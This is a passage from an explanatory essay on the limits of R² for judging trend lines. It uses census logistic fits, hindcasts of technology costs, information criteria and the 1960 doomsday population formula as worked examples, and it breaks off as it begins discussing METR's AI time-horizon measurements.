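The first term is a straight line and the second is a V shape, which is uncorrelated with t because it is symmetrical. For a window of length 1, t has a variance of 1/12 and |t| has a variance of 1/48, so

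$$R^2 = \frac{1}{1 + \frac{1}{4}\left(\frac{b-a}{a+b}\right)^2}$$

The table applies this to a quantity that doubles every year for five years and then grows at the new rate for five more. The last column assumes the new rate continues for ten years after the data end.

| Growth rate in the second half | R² | Line's forecast ten years after the data end |
|---|---|---|
| Halves | 0.973 | too high by a factor of 8.7 |
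| Doubles | 0.973 | too low by a factor of 76 |
| Triples | 0.94 | too low by a factor of 5,800 |
| Drops to zero | 0.80 | too high by a factor of 76 |

The formula depends only on the relative size of the change, so R² is the same whether the growth rate halves or doubles, even though the forecast would need opposite corrections.

A recent change is even harder to see. If growth stops completely for the final tenth of the window, such as the last year of a ten-year series, R² is still 0.997. Planners care most about recent changes, but these affect R² least because few readings follow them.

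### Pearl and Reed's population curve

The US census is a real series long enough to test all three curves. In 1845 Pierre-François Verhulst, the Belgian mathematician who named the logistic curve, used the American counts from 1790 to 1840 as his example of unhindered exponential growth. In 1920 Raymond Pearl and Lowell Reed, who had derived the same equation independently, fitted it to the thirteen counts from 1790 to 1910. They reasoned that a population's growth is proportional to both its present size and the land's unused capacity to support it. Their curve has a ceiling of 197 million and an inflection point around 1914, so the data stopped at 47% of the supposed ceiling, much like the series above that ends at t = 0.

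*The Logistic Curve and the Census Count of 1940* (Pearl, Reed and Kish, 1940) tabulates the census counts and the logistic curve's values. A single exponential and a piecewise trend can also be fitted to the same counts. In the best-fitting piecewise trend, growth drops from 34% to 24% per decade in 1863.

| Curve fitted to 1790–1910 | R² on the log scale | 1940, millions | 2000, millions |
|---|---|---|---|
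| One exponential | 0.995 | 237 | 1,180 |
| Logistic | 0.9998 | 136 | 185 |
| Two exponentials joined in 1863 | 0.9998 | 179 | 653 |
| Census count | | 131 | 281 |

The logistic and piecewise trends have the same R² to four decimal places, but their values for 2000 differ by a factor of 3.5. The actual count fell between them. The single exponential has a lower but still high R² of 0.995, and its value for 2000 is more than four times the actual count.

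For several decades the logistic did well. It was 1.6% too high for 1920, 0.3% too low for 1930 and 3.7% too high for 1940. Pearl and colleagues then fitted a new logistic to all sixteen counts up to 1940. The new curve matched these counts more closely, with a typical error of 0.88 million compared with the old curve's 1.37 million, and had a lower ceiling of 184 million. They declined to say which curve would better forecast the 1950 census. Texas A&M University's *U.S. Population Data* gives that count as 151.3 million. The old curve was less than 2% too low, and the better-fitting new curve was 5% too low. By 1970 the population had passed both ceilings. A logistic that Texas A&M University fitted to the counts up to 2000 has a ceiling of 443 million.

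In their 1920 paper, Pearl and Reed wrote that fitting a curve to raw data cannot by itself demonstrate the law behind the growth. They said that their forecast would hold only if no "cataclysmic alteration" changed the conditions, and promised a new curve if one did. This condition is reasonable, but it weakens the forecast because people can blame almost any failure on changed conditions. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics article concludes that the close fit to the American counts wrongly gave the logistic curve the status of a universal law.

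### How many other curves fit

The mathematician William Feller challenged the standing of the logistic curve in 1940. *An Investigation of the Logistic Model of Population Growth* (Winley, 2011) describes how he took S-shaped data from an experiment, picked several S-shaped functions at random, and ranked them by the usual criteria of best fit. The logistic came last. Feller concluded that its agreement with observed growth added no significant support beyond the plausibility of the reasoning behind it. His point also applies to the function that ranked first, since he had picked it at random.

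Savageau notes that every cumulative probability distribution levels off at a limit and so could serve as a growth curve. *Best fitting tumor growth models of the von Bertalanffy-PütterType* describes a search through 106,599 growth laws, each with its own pair of exponents, for the one that best matched a tumour's growth over 114 days. Of these laws, 17,403 had a squared error within 10% of the lowest, and 2,315 were within 1%. The logistic's squared error was 26% above the lowest.

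S-shaped curves can fit equally well and still imply different ceilings. A logistic has its inflection point at half its ceiling, while the Gompertz curve, which also has three constants, has its inflection point at 37%. If a quantity is just passing its inflection point, a logistic implies that it will double from there, and a Gompertz curve implies that it will grow by a factor of 2.7. Winsor, in *The Gompertz curve as a growth curve*, saw no reason to expect the Gompertz to fit a wider range of data than any other three-constant S-curve. *A General Description of Growth Trends* (2022) points out that most curves for the spread of innovations are asymmetric, usually with a longer upper part than a logistic allows. A good logistic fit also doesn't establish that a ceiling exists, because the equation has one built in.

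Taking logarithms can make growth curves even harder to tell apart. Tumour researchers often test for Gompertz growth by transforming the data, in effect taking the logarithm twice, and then looking for a straight line. *The model muddle* (2012) applies this test to four growth laws, three with a ceiling and one without, and all four produce approximately straight lines.

### Spain's epidemic in March 2020

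When an epidemic's curve bends downwards, infections may be about to peak, or they may be settling into slower exponential growth. Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *Predictability*, examined these two possibilities with Spanish COVID-19 data from March 2020. Their model divides the population into people who are susceptible, confined, infected, and recovered or dead. People enter confinement at a rate q and leave it at a rate p. If few enough leave, infections peak and then decline. Otherwise infections keep growing exponentially, but more slowly, until the virus runs short of people to infect.

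The model matched the active cases from 1 to 29 March well when fitted to them, but its 95% band for the following weeks included both a flattening curve and continued exponential growth. The epidemic peaked because of the confinement in only 26% of the parameter sets consistent with the data.

At the median estimates, the epidemic is close to the boundary between growth and decline. Cases double about every 1.7 days before confinement and eventually about every 31 days under it. The estimated rate of leaving confinement is 0.7% a day. If it were 0.3%, with everything else unchanged, the epidemic would shrink. A month of case counts in which the curve had only just begun to bend is not enough to distinguish between two rates that small.

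The peak came around 18 April, but Spain had closed all non-essential businesses on 30 March, after the data ended, and Castro and colleagues think the closure may have helped. The timing of the peak therefore does not show that the 26% was too low. They also fitted the model to noise-free data generated from it. The range of possible futures remained wide, and the fit gave a 3% chance that confinement would control the epidemic, when in fact it would not. A fit that allowed for no error would recover the model's constants exactly from such data, but their procedure, like any suitable for real data, also estimates the size of the error.

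### Adjusted R², AIC and BIC

Statisticians have several remedies for the weaknesses of R². One group penalises extra parameters, because a curve with more adjustable constants can bend closer to the data whether or not it is right. With n observations and p parameters, the adjusted R² is

$$R^2_{adj} = 1 - (1 - R^2)\frac{n-1}{n-p}$$

The Akaike information criterion (AIC) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) start from the likelihood L, the probability of the data under the fitted model. Lower values are better:

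$$\text{AIC} = 2p - 2\ln L \qquad \text{BIC} = p\ln n - 2\ln L$$

With normally distributed errors, −2 ln L equals n times the logarithm of the average squared residual, plus a constant. An extra parameter must therefore reduce that term by more than 2 to lower the AIC, and by more than ln n to lower the BIC. A corrected version, AICc, penalizes extra parameters more heavily in small samples by adding 2p(p+1)/(n−p−1) to the AIC.

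Spiess and Neumeyer (2010), in *An evaluation of R2 as an inadequate measure for nonlinear models*, tested how well measures of fit such as R-squared identify the right curve. They fitted a three-parameter S-curve to 26 readings from a laboratory method that tracks DNA as it is copied, and treated the fitted curve as the truth. They then made 2,000 datasets at each of six noise levels by adding random noise to the curve, from about 0.1% to 4% of the data's range. They fitted nine S-shaped models to each dataset. The models had three to five parameters, and one of them was the true model.

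Even at the highest noise level, the average adjusted R² was above 0.99 for all nine models. At a noise level of 0.02, the true model averaged 0.99998 and a rival three-parameter model averaged 0.99958. The AICc difference between them was 78, equivalent to odds of more than 10¹⁶ to one in favour of the true model. The next table shows the share of datasets in which each measure ranked the true model first.

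| Noise (standard deviation) | Adjusted R² | AICc | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 43% | 82% | 83% |
| 0.1 | 48% | 83% | 84% |
| 0.4 | 35% | 49% | 50% |

Adjusted R² did badly because its penalty for extra parameters is too small. In large samples, a useless extra parameter improves adjusted R² about 32% of the time and AIC about 16% of the time. With 26 readings, it improves BIC about 7% of the time.

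The result is a good reason to use AICc or BIC instead of R² when comparing curves. But Spiess and Neumeyer tested every measure under favourable conditions. The candidates were all S-curves and always included the true model, and the readings reached 97% of the true curve's ceiling, so they already showed it levelling off. A forecaster usually wants to know whether a curve will level off at all.

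For the U.S. census counts from 1790 to 1910, the logistic's AIC is about 39 lower than the single exponential's, which is overwhelming evidence of a bend. It is only about 3 lower than the piecewise trend's, a modest difference, yet the logistic gives 185 million for 2000 and the piecewise trend gives 653 million. Mahaffy, in *Math 636*, calculates that the population grew by 35.1%, 36.4% and 33.1% in the first three decades, and notes that the rate stayed almost constant until 1860. A log-linear fit to just the eight counts from 1790 to 1860 has an R² of 0.9999 and an adjusted R² of 0.9998. Adding a curvature term reduces the squared residuals by less than 1%, so AIC, AICc and BIC all rank the plain exponential first. However, its value for 1940 is 331 million, two and a half times the actual count.

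Information criteria can also give different rankings once the curve has begun to bend. For the logistic that ends at half its ceiling, with eleven readings and scatter of a factor of 1.4, fitting a logistic instead of a straight line would typically reduce the squared residuals by about 27%. That is enough for the logistic to rank first under BIC, where the threshold is 20%, but not under AICc, where it is 38%. Two analysts following standard practice could therefore disagree about whether there is a ceiling.

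Both criteria only rank the candidate models against each other. *Testing models and methods*, a textbook chapter on evolutionary trees, gives an example where the AIC for logistic growth in the number of species is 60 lower than for growth at a constant rate. The estimated ceiling is 1,000 species, but the tree had 2,000 before the author removed most of them to imitate incomplete data. The chapter describes the analysis as "likely publishable", although both the model and the ceiling were wrong.

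### Residual plots

Altmann's advice to check the residuals for a pattern works well on the noise-free logistic that ends at half its ceiling. The first three points are below the line, the next six above it and the last two below. This arch indicates that growth is slowing. The single exponential for 1790–1910 gives the same pattern, with the counts below the line for the first three censuses, above it for the next eight and below it for the last two. By 1910 the line is 16% too high. A plot of the residuals would have cast doubt on the forecast of 1,180 million, despite the R² of 0.995.

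Simon Fraser University's *Population and Ecological Models* tells students to reject a model if its residuals do not look like the errors it assumes, however significant its parameters are. This is good advice for curves with independent errors, but in a series that grows by random steps, an arch in the residuals may come from a few slow years that happened to fall late in the window. The residual plot shows that a straight line with independent scatter is wrong, but not whether the arch comes from a ceiling, a change in growth rate or chance.

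The residuals for the counts up to 1860 show no arch. They change sign several times, and none is larger than 1.4%. A careful analyst in 1860 would have plotted them, seen nothing suspicious, and extended the line.

### Leave-one-out cross-validation

Cross-validation scores a curve on points not used to fit it, which seems much closer to forecasting. In the leave-one-out version, the analyst removes one observation, fits the curve to the rest, and records the error in predicting the missing value. The analyst repeats this for every observation and averages the squared errors. A curve that bends to follow individual points scores badly because it misses those points when they are left out of the fit.

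The log-linear fit to the eight counts up to 1860 has a typical leave-one-out error of 1.1%, but the same line is 152% too high for 1940. Leave-one-out testing mostly measures how well the line fills in a missing year with neighbours on both sides. Only the removal of 1860 resembles a forecast, and it tests a prediction only ten years ahead, whereas 1940 is eighty years ahead.

Removing the last point is often the most informative step. For the logistic that ends at half its ceiling, a line fitted to the first ten readings is 66% too high at the eleventh. Averaging that error with those from leaving out each of the other ten readings gives a typical error of 21%, which sounds tolerable for a quantity that has grown 11,000-fold. Forecasters therefore prefer a hindcast that holds back a whole block of the latest data. This can reveal a bend anywhere inside the block, but not one that comes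 after the latest reading.

All these remedies compare a fitted curve with the data only at the observed dates. Two curves with nearly the same values at those dates have nearly the same residuals, likelihoods and cross-validation errors, however much they differ afterwards. Only the penalty for extra parameters then separates them, and it favours the curve with fewer parameters even when growth has a ceiling or a rise has yet to begin. *An Anchored Logistic Family for Bounded Trait Measurement and Growth* (2026), which compares models of how people's abilities develop, includes a case of late growth after a plateau and notes that nothing recorded during the plateau predicts the rise.

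### Should the simplest curve win?

When the curves fit equally well, one could argue that forecasters should choose the simplest. An exponential has two constants and a logistic has three. If the third constant does not improve the fit, leaving it out avoids fitting noise, and forecasters who add a bend without evidence can put it anywhere they like.

The argument for the simpler curve is sound for short forecasts. Suppose a quantity is growing logistically and, unknown to the forecaster, is at 5% of its ceiling. After one doubling time at its initial growth rate, the exponential puts it at 10% of the ceiling and the logistic at 9.5%. The exponential is about 5% too high, which is probably less than the error from estimating the ceiling. After five doubling times, the exponential puts it at 160% of the ceiling and the logistic at 63%. The same data therefore cannot support the exponential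 equally well for both forecasts. The argument is weakest when people extend a trend by many doublings, as they sometimes do with METR's time horizons.

Choosing the exponential also means assuming a particular value of K, because the exponential is a logistic with an infinite ceiling. Data that are compatible with an infinite ceiling are usually compatible with a wide range of finite ones too. For the American counts up to 1860, a forecaster could have reported that the growth rate was about 34% a decade and that the counts showed no sign of a ceiling, without claiming that there was none. Pearl and Reed's curve illustrates the opposite mistake of relying on a particular finite ceiling. They had good reasons to expect a limit, and their data did contain a bend, but the population passed their ceiling within fifty years of the paper. Evidence about land, migration and birth rates might have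 narrowed the range of plausible ceilings, but tiny differences in R² could not.

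## Forecast error on data the line has not seen

Waiting for new data to test a trend line can take decades, so analysts usually run a hindcast. They fit the line to data up to a past date and compare its forecasts with what happened next.

### How to run a hindcast

1. Choose a past cut-off and set aside everything after it. Ideally this includes later revisions to earlier figures, because a forecaster at the time would not have had them.
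2. Fit the line to the remaining data. Any other choice, such as the starting year or the type of curve, should also depend only on these data.
3. Forecast several distances ahead, such as one, five and ten years.
4. Score each forecast by its log error, the logarithm of the forecast minus the logarithm of the actual value. In base 2, an error of +1 means that the forecast was twice the actual value, and −1 means that it was half.
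5. Move the cut-off forward by one reading and repeat. Then summarise the errors separately for each distance ahead.

The log error gives equal weight to a forecast that is double the actual value and one that is half of it. Keeping the sign of the error is useful because a series of errors in the same direction suggests that the growth rate has changed.

If a quantity doubles once a year for five years and then twice a year for the next five, a straight line fitted to its logarithms has an R² of 0.973, according to the formula for piecewise trends in the previous section. The line typically differs from the data by a factor of 1.65. Extended to year 15, it forecasts 21.25 doublings since year 0.

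| Growth from year 10 to year 15 | Actual doublings by year 15 | Line's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Two doublings a year | 25 | 13 times too low |
| One doubling a year | 20 | 2.4 times too high |
| None | 15 | 76 times too high |

An expected error of about a factor of 1.65 would be too small in every case. A hindcast would have given some warning. The next table uses one reading a year, starting in year 0, and fits a separate line for each cut-off. It also includes a simpler forecast that adds the average past growth to the last value. Every forecast in the table is too low by the factor shown.

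| Cut-off | R² up to the cut-off | Line, one year ahead | Line, at year 10 | Last value plus average growth, one year ahead | Last value plus average growth, at year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 5 | 1 | 2.0 | 32 | 2.0 | 32 |
| Year 6 | 0.985 | 2.7 | 17 | 1.8 | 10 |
| Year 7 | 0.973 | 3.0 | 8.9 | 1.6 | 4.4 |
| Year 8 | 0.970 | 3.2 | 5.0 | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| Year 9 | 0.970 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

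The line with a perfect R² makes the worst forecast for year 10. The line's one-year errors grow after year 6, even though the data include more of the fast growth, because the slow early years still keep the line too low. An analyst in year 10 who saw five consecutive misses in the same direction would have good reason to distrust the line, but could not tell from the hindcast which of the three futures to expect.

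### The naive forecast and out-of-sample R²

The simpler forecast in the table is a common benchmark, known as a naive forecast. If the logarithm of the quantity is y₀ at the start and yₙ after n years, the naive forecast for τ years later is

$$\hat{y}_{n+\tau} = y_n + \tau\,\frac{y_n - y_0}{n}$$

A drift forecast uses only the first and last readings, while a fitted line uses all of them. But the fitted line's forecast starts from the line's value, which may be well above or below the latest reading.

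Which forecast does better depends on what causes the scatter. If the quantity grows by random steps, each step has a lasting effect, so the latest value is the best starting point for a forecast. If growth is perfectly steady and the scatter is only measurement error, the line does better because it averages out the errors. With twenty readings, the line's estimate of the true value one year ahead then typically misses by 0.46 times the scatter, compared with 1.05 times for the naive forecast.

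A version of R² for forecasts compares the line with a benchmark:

$$R^2_{\text{out}} = 1 - \frac{\text{sum of the line's squared forecast errors}}{\text{sum of the benchmark's squared forecast errors}}$$

The ordinary R² of a least-squares line cannot be negative, because the flat line at the average is one of the candidates and the fitted line must fit the data at least as well. On later data, the fitted line can do worse than the flat line. Out-of-sample R² is negative whenever the fitted line's squared errors add up to more than the benchmark's.

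In the example, the squared log errors of the line's five one-year forecasts sum to 11.2, compared with 2.9 for the naive forecasts. Out-of-sample R² is therefore 1 − 11.2/2.9, or about −2.9, although all five lines have an in-sample R² of at least 0.97. If the benchmark is instead the average of all past logarithms, its squared errors sum to 265 and the same forecasts have an out-of-sample R² of 0.96. For a growing series, the past average is as easy to beat out of sample as in sample, so an out-of-sample R² means little unless the analyst names the benchmark.

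### Leave-future-out validation

Bürkner, Gabry and Vehtari (2019), in *Approximate leave-future-out cross-validation for Bayesian time series models*, describe a hindcast for probabilistic forecasts. The analyst fits the model to a chosen minimum number of observations and forecasts the next one or few. The score is the logarithm of the probability density that the model gave to the values that actually occurred. The analyst then adds an observation, repeats the procedure to the end of the series, and sums the scores, with a higher total being better. Unlike a log error, this score penalises forecasts whose range is too narrow.

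Leave-one-out validation uses later observations to predict earlier ones. Bürkner and colleagues measured the effect in simulated 200-observation series from six kinds of process. Leave-one-out overstated the accuracy of one-step-ahead forecasts for every process except the one with a constant level and independent noise, and the bias was especially clear for series with a trend.

They found the same bias in 98 annual measurements of Lake Huron's water level, using a model that forecast each year from the previous four. Leave-one-out gave a score of −88.9 and leave-future-out gave −93.5. Over the 78 years they forecast, that difference averages only about 6% per year in the probability density of the observed level. Lake levels change slowly, though, and these forecasts were for just one year ahead.

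The difference is larger in the doubling example. The typical leave-one-out error for the eleven readings is a factor of 2.0, and the typical error for the five one-year hindcasts is a factor of 2.8. The only five-year hindcast in the table is off by a factor of 32.

### Hindcasts of 62 technologies

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues ran hindcasts on 62 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware and energy. The data for each technology gave its inflation-adjusted unit cost and annual production for 10 to 39 years. At each cut-off year, they fitted several proposed laws by least squares to all the earlier data, forecast the later costs, and recorded the size of the log error.

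One law was a general form of Moore's law, the log-linear fit, in which cost falls exponentially with time. Another was Wright's law, proposed in 1936 for aircraft, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Wright's law gave the most accurate forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. The two are hard to tell apart because production grew roughly exponentially in almost every case, and the laws coincide when both production and cost follow exponentials.

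The square root of the log error grew roughly linearly with the forecast horizon, by about 0.025 a year, so the error itself grows faster the further ahead the forecast looks. If the root error starts at 0.2, in base-10 logarithms, the typical forecast is off by a factor of 1.1 at the start, 1.6 after ten years and 3.1 after twenty. For solar electricity, whose data ended in 2009, the expected error was about a factor of two for 2020 and about five for 2030.

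These results are encouraging for exponential trends. A forecast that misses by a factor of 1.6 after ten years is useful if the cost is likely to fall tenfold in that time. But accuracy varied widely between technologies, with beer and aluminium among the more predictable. Nagy and colleagues found that these differences were about ten times as large as the differences between the laws, so the technology a line describes is a better guide to its forecast accuracy than the law that produced it.

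Agreement between the two laws is also weak evidence that a forecast is right. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, a later test of the same two laws, found that they usually erred in the same direction and by a similar amount.

### How error grows with distance

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, looked for a formula for the size of the error. They modelled each technology's log cost as a random walk with drift, which changes each year by a fixed amount plus a random shock. Like the naive forecast, their forecasts added the average of recent yearly changes to the last observed cost. On average, they were more accurate than the fitted trend line, particularly at short horizons.

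They started with 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. Each forecast used only six years of data, which gave five yearly changes. They made 6,391 forecasts, one from every possible cut-off for each later year in the data, up to twenty years ahead.

If yearly changes have a standard deviation K and the forecaster averages the last m of them, the expected squared log error τ years ahead is

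$$K^2\left(\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}\right)$$

The first term comes from future shocks. Each year adds an independent shock with variance K², so after τ years their total variance is K²τ. This variance would remain even if the forecaster knew the true average growth rate. The second term comes from estimating that rate. The average of m changes has variance K²/m, and the forecast multiplies the error in that average by τ, so the term is K²τ²/m. When the forecaster must also estimate K from a few changes, the expected squared error relative to that estimate is larger by a factor of (m−1)/(m−3).

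The actual errors grew with the forecast horizon much as the formula predicts, but squared errors were about twice as large as they would be if shocks were independent. Good and bad years tend to come in runs, so Farmer and Lafond added a correlation between neighbouring shocks and adjusted it to match the observed errors. The next table applies their formulas to a technology whose yearly changes vary by about 10% around the average.

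| Years ahead | Six years of data | Seventeen years of data | Seventeen years, with correlated shocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | factor of 1.12 | factor of 1.11 | factor of 1.11 |
| 5 | factor of 1.4 | factor of 1.3 | factor of 1.4 |
| 10 | factor of 1.7 | factor of 1.5 | factor of 1.7 |
| 20 | factor of 2.7 | factor of 2.0 | factor of 2.5 |

The formula for forecast error depends on K, the amount of data and the distance ahead, but not on R². For memory chips (DRAM), one of the technologies in the study, the natural logarithm of cost fell by an average of 0.45 a year over 37 years, with K = 0.38. For low-density polyethylene, a plastic also in the study, it fell by an average of 0.10 a year over 17 years, with K = 0.06. If the shocks are independent, the formula for random growth given earlier puts the expected R² of a straight-line fit between 0.98 and 0.99 for both. But when all the available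 years are used to estimate the growth rate, the typical ten-year forecast error is a factor of about 3.9 for memory chips and about 1.3 for polyethylene.

Some series contained clear breaks in trend, but Farmer and Lafond concluded that these were not large or common enough to make forecasting useless. They could therefore use the record of forecast errors across many technologies to attach probabilities to their forecasts, which planners can use. For solar panels, which had become about 10% cheaper each year since 1980, they estimated a roughly 5% chance that the price in 2030 would be higher than in 2013.

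Moore's law has also done well on its original subject, transistor counts. Zhang and colleagues (2019) fitted it to counts from 1970 to 2014 and forecast the next four years. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review, reports that all the later counts fell within the forecast ranges. Four years is a short test for a 44-year trend, and a wide enough range would contain almost any outcome, but the exponential did continue. The same review describes a 2021 comparison of expert judgement with Moore's and Wright's laws for six energy technologies, in which costs fell faster than every method forecast. Farmer and Lafond, however, found a slight tendency for progress to be slower than forecast more than eleven years ahead. An analyst therefore cannot correct exponential forecasts by always adjusting them in the same direction.

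### Does a closer fit mean a better forecast?

Spyros Makridakis tested forecasting methods in competitions where entrants forecast values that the organisers had held back. The 1982 competition used 1,001 series, many of them from business and economics. Complex methods gained little or nothing over simple ones. Research in this period also found that closeness of fit to past data was only loosely related to forecast accuracy, although statisticians had widely expected the best-fitting model to forecast best. It also found that accuracy one step ahead was a poor guide to accuracy further out.

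Pant and Starbuck (1990), in *Innocents in the Forest*, explain why simple forecasting methods are hard to beat. Many series have inertia, so a random event affects the values long afterwards. This makes straight-line extrapolation accurate over short periods, while complex methods tend to fit random noise as if it were information. The same inertia makes it easy to draw wrong conclusions about causes, so a line can forecast next year well even when the forecaster misunderstands why the quantity is growing.

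In the 62-technology study, Nagy and colleagues tested Moore's and Wright's laws alongside a model by the economist William Nordhaus in which cost depends on both time and cumulative production. The Nordhaus model fitted past data well, but its forecast errors were so large and inconsistent that the researchers left it out of their main comparison. When time and production rise together, no one can tell from the data how much of the fall in cost is due to each, so the fitted model might combine a large effect of one with an opposite effect of the other. These effects offset each other in past data but no longer do so once production grows at a different rate.

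Residual scatter is also a poor guide to forecast error. Farmer and Lafond cite several studies in which forecasters used the residuals from past data to set a range for future values, and the ranges turned out too narrow. The residuals come from the same points used to fit the line, and they don't account for shocks that accumulate after the data end.

Fit still matters. A line that is off by a factor of three on most of the data it was fitted to is unlikely to forecast next year's value within 10%, unless the scatter becomes much smaller.

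### The forecast of infinite population on 13 November 2026

In 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published a paper in *Science* titled "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". They had collected 24 estimates of world population, going back to the time of Christ, and fitted a curve that rises faster than any exponential. With t as the year, the population is

$$N = \frac{179\ \text{billion}}{(2026.87 - t)^{0.99}}$$

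"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" models world population with a formula whose denominator approaches zero as t approaches 2026.87, so the predicted population goes to infinity. The doubling time, which is constant in exponential growth, shrinks in proportion to the time remaining. The paper justifies this by arguing that people can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population may become better at overcoming the limits of its environment.

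The curve fitted well, with a typical error of about 7% over a period in which its values grew nearly thirtyfold. If the points had been spread evenly along the curve on logarithmic axes, that error would give an R² of about 0.99. The next table compares the curve with United Nations estimates for later years. The last column is a naive forecast that extends the growth rate of the 1950s from 1960 onward.

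| Year | 1960 formula, billions | UN estimate, billions | Naive forecast, billions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 3.59 | 4.07 | 4.01 |
| 2000 | 6.89 | 6.15 | 6.43 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.84 | 9.38 |

The formula's forecast was 12% too low for 1975, 12% too high for 2000 and 3.4 times the actual population for 2020. The naive forecast, an ordinary exponential through just the 1950 and 1960 populations, was within 2% for 1975, 5% for 2000 and 20% for 2020. It has a small unfair advantage because those two populations are modern estimates that forecasters did not have at the time.

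For decades the 1960 formula seemed accurate. James Serrin asked in *Science* in 1975 whether doomsday was on target, and Umpleby reported there in 1987 that world population was "Still Ahead of Schedule". The formula gave 4.66 billion for 1987 and the UN figure is 5.04 billion, so the title was correct. But the formula implied growth of 2.5% a year by then, and the actual rate was about 1.8%, so the population's lead over the curve was shrinking. By the UN estimates, the lead was about 8% in 1960, 13% in the mid-1970s and 8% again by 1987. The historian Alan MacEachern, quoted by Gibbs (2026) in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, dates the loss of accuracy to around 1993, which is about when the curve overtook the UN estimates. Comparing growth rates would have shown the problem by 1975, when actual growth had already fallen below the formula's rate.

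The 1960 paper said that Charlemagne, with the evidence available to him, could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. The paper measured these errors against the date from its own fit, which had not been tested, so they do not show that the forecast improved as data accumulated. A real hindcast would have forecast the population in 1900, for example, from estimates up to 1800.

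The date was also less certain than the paper's margin of 5.5 years either way suggested, because that margin was valid only if the formula was right. *End of the world in 2026?* shows that a doomsday around 2100, with an exponent of 1.17 instead of 0.99, also fits the data reasonably well. If the two curves agree in 1958, the curve with the later doomsday gives about 5.3 billion people in 2020, a fifth of the original formula's figure.

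The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs that the exact date, 13 November, was von Foerster's birthday and was a joke. Rocha (2026), who discussed the paper with von Foerster, says in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* that von Foerster's paper was meant to show how hopeless it was to assume that past conditions would persist, and to encourage people to control population growth before nature did. On this reading, the failed forecast supports the paper's argument. The forecast is still a useful test of curve fitting, because the data and the close fit were real whatever the intention.

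Cohen attributes the failure to people choosing to have fewer children, a possibility the curve left out. United Nations demographers project births and deaths explicitly, and they have done much better. Our World in Data found that most of the UN's past projections of world population differed from the latest estimates by 1% to 2%. For 1980, the UN's 1968 projection was 4.46 billion, while the 1960 formula gives 3.97 billion. The actual figure was 4.44 billion.

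### Objections to hindcasts

The forecasts in a hindcast often cover overlapping periods, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent forecasts. Suppose a series covers 30 years and each forecast needs at least six years of data. That allows fifteen forecasts ten years ahead, but at most two of them cover periods that don't overlap. A single recession or breakthrough could affect most of the fifteen. Farmer and Lafond dealt with this by simulating their model many times, running the same overlapping hindcasts on the simulated data, and checking whether the real errors were within the simulated range.

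Pooling technologies helps, but long series can outweigh short ones in the total. By Farmer and Lafond's counting rule, the 79-year series for US milk costs supplies 1,270 of their 6,391 forecasts, about a fifth, while sorbitol, a sweetener with eight years of data, supplies three. Farmer and Lafond report that weighting every technology equally did not change the overall results.

Hindsight can also enter through the choice of cases. Farmer and Lafond used each full series to decide which technologies were improving, including the years they would later forecast, which a forecaster at the cut-off could not have seen. They excluded thirteen technologies, among them nuclear electricity, whose cost had risen. The published errors therefore apply to technologies that did improve, and a forecaster who has to pick from all the technologies that look promising should expect somewhat larger errors.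 *Probabilistic projections of global wind and solar power growth* instead tests its method, along with exponential and logistic fits, on gas turbines, nuclear power and mobile phones, which have largely finished spreading. This allows it to score forecasts made before growth slowed, although this selection also relies on hindsight.

The choice of cut-off can also change how accurate a forecast appears. In the doubling example, a line fitted to years 0 to 2 forecasts year 5 exactly, while a line fitted to years 0 to 6 is about nine times too low for year 9. Both are three-year forecasts of the same series. An analyst who knows when the growth rate changed can produce either result, perhaps unintentionally. Reporting the results for every possible cut-off removes much of this freedom, but the analyst still chooses how many past years to use. Inoue and Rossi (2011), in *Out-of-Sample Forecast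 Tests Robust to the Choice of Window Size*, propose tests designed not to depend on a single choice of window.

Inoue and Kilian (2002), in *In-Sample or Out-of-Sample Tests of Predictability*, point out that a hindcast may miss a real relationship, because splitting the data leaves less information for each part of the test and so lowers its statistical power. Economists often find that a variable, such as the ratio of dividends to share prices, appears to predict another within the sample but not in a hindcast. Many conclude that the in-sample result was spurious, but the hindcast's lower power could also explain the difference.

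For a straight line with independent scatter, fitting only the first ten of twenty evenly spaced readings makes the standard error of the slope 2.8 times as large as with all twenty. A slope that is clearly different from zero in the full series may then be indistinguishable from zero.

A hindcast does not by itself protect against data mining. A researcher who tries fifty models can report the one with the best hindcast as easily as the one with the best fit, because the "future" data are already available. Inoue and Kilian show that in-sample and out-of-sample tests are equally reliable when no real relationship exists, as long as the significance threshold accounts for the number of models tried. In many practical cases, the in-sample test is then more likely to detect a real relationship. The published version, Inoue and Kilian (2005), also argues that neither data mining nor unmodelled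 structural change plausibly explains why in-sample tests find predictability more often.

Their argument is persuasive on the question they ask, whether a predictive relationship exists at all. For a growth trend, this means asking whether the slope differs from zero, which nobody doubts for most technology series. They say that choosing the better forecasting model is a different problem, in which a model known to be wrong can be the better choice. Their proofs also assume that the predictor is stationary, meaning its statistical behaviour stays the same over time, but the predictor in a trend line is the calendar date, which always rises.

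A real relationship can still make forecasts worse if there are too few data to estimate it precisely. *In-Sample Tests of Predictive* (2009) proposes an in-sample test of whether the estimate is precise enough to improve a forecast. Such a test uses all the data and still assesses forecasting, which R² does not. It also assumes that the relationship stays the same after the data end, and only forecasts that have been checked against outcomes provide evidence of how often that happens.

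## The AI time-horizon trend and its R-squared

METR's chart of time horizons is among the most cited trend lines in AI. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) found that the length of tasks AI systems can complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The fitted line has an R² close to one. AI companies have released many systems since the paper was published, so the line's forecasts can now be compared with later measurements.

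### How METR measures a time horizon

An AI system's time horizon is the task length, measured in the time a human expert needs, at which the system succeeds half the time. The system is usually several times faster than the expert on the tasks it completes.

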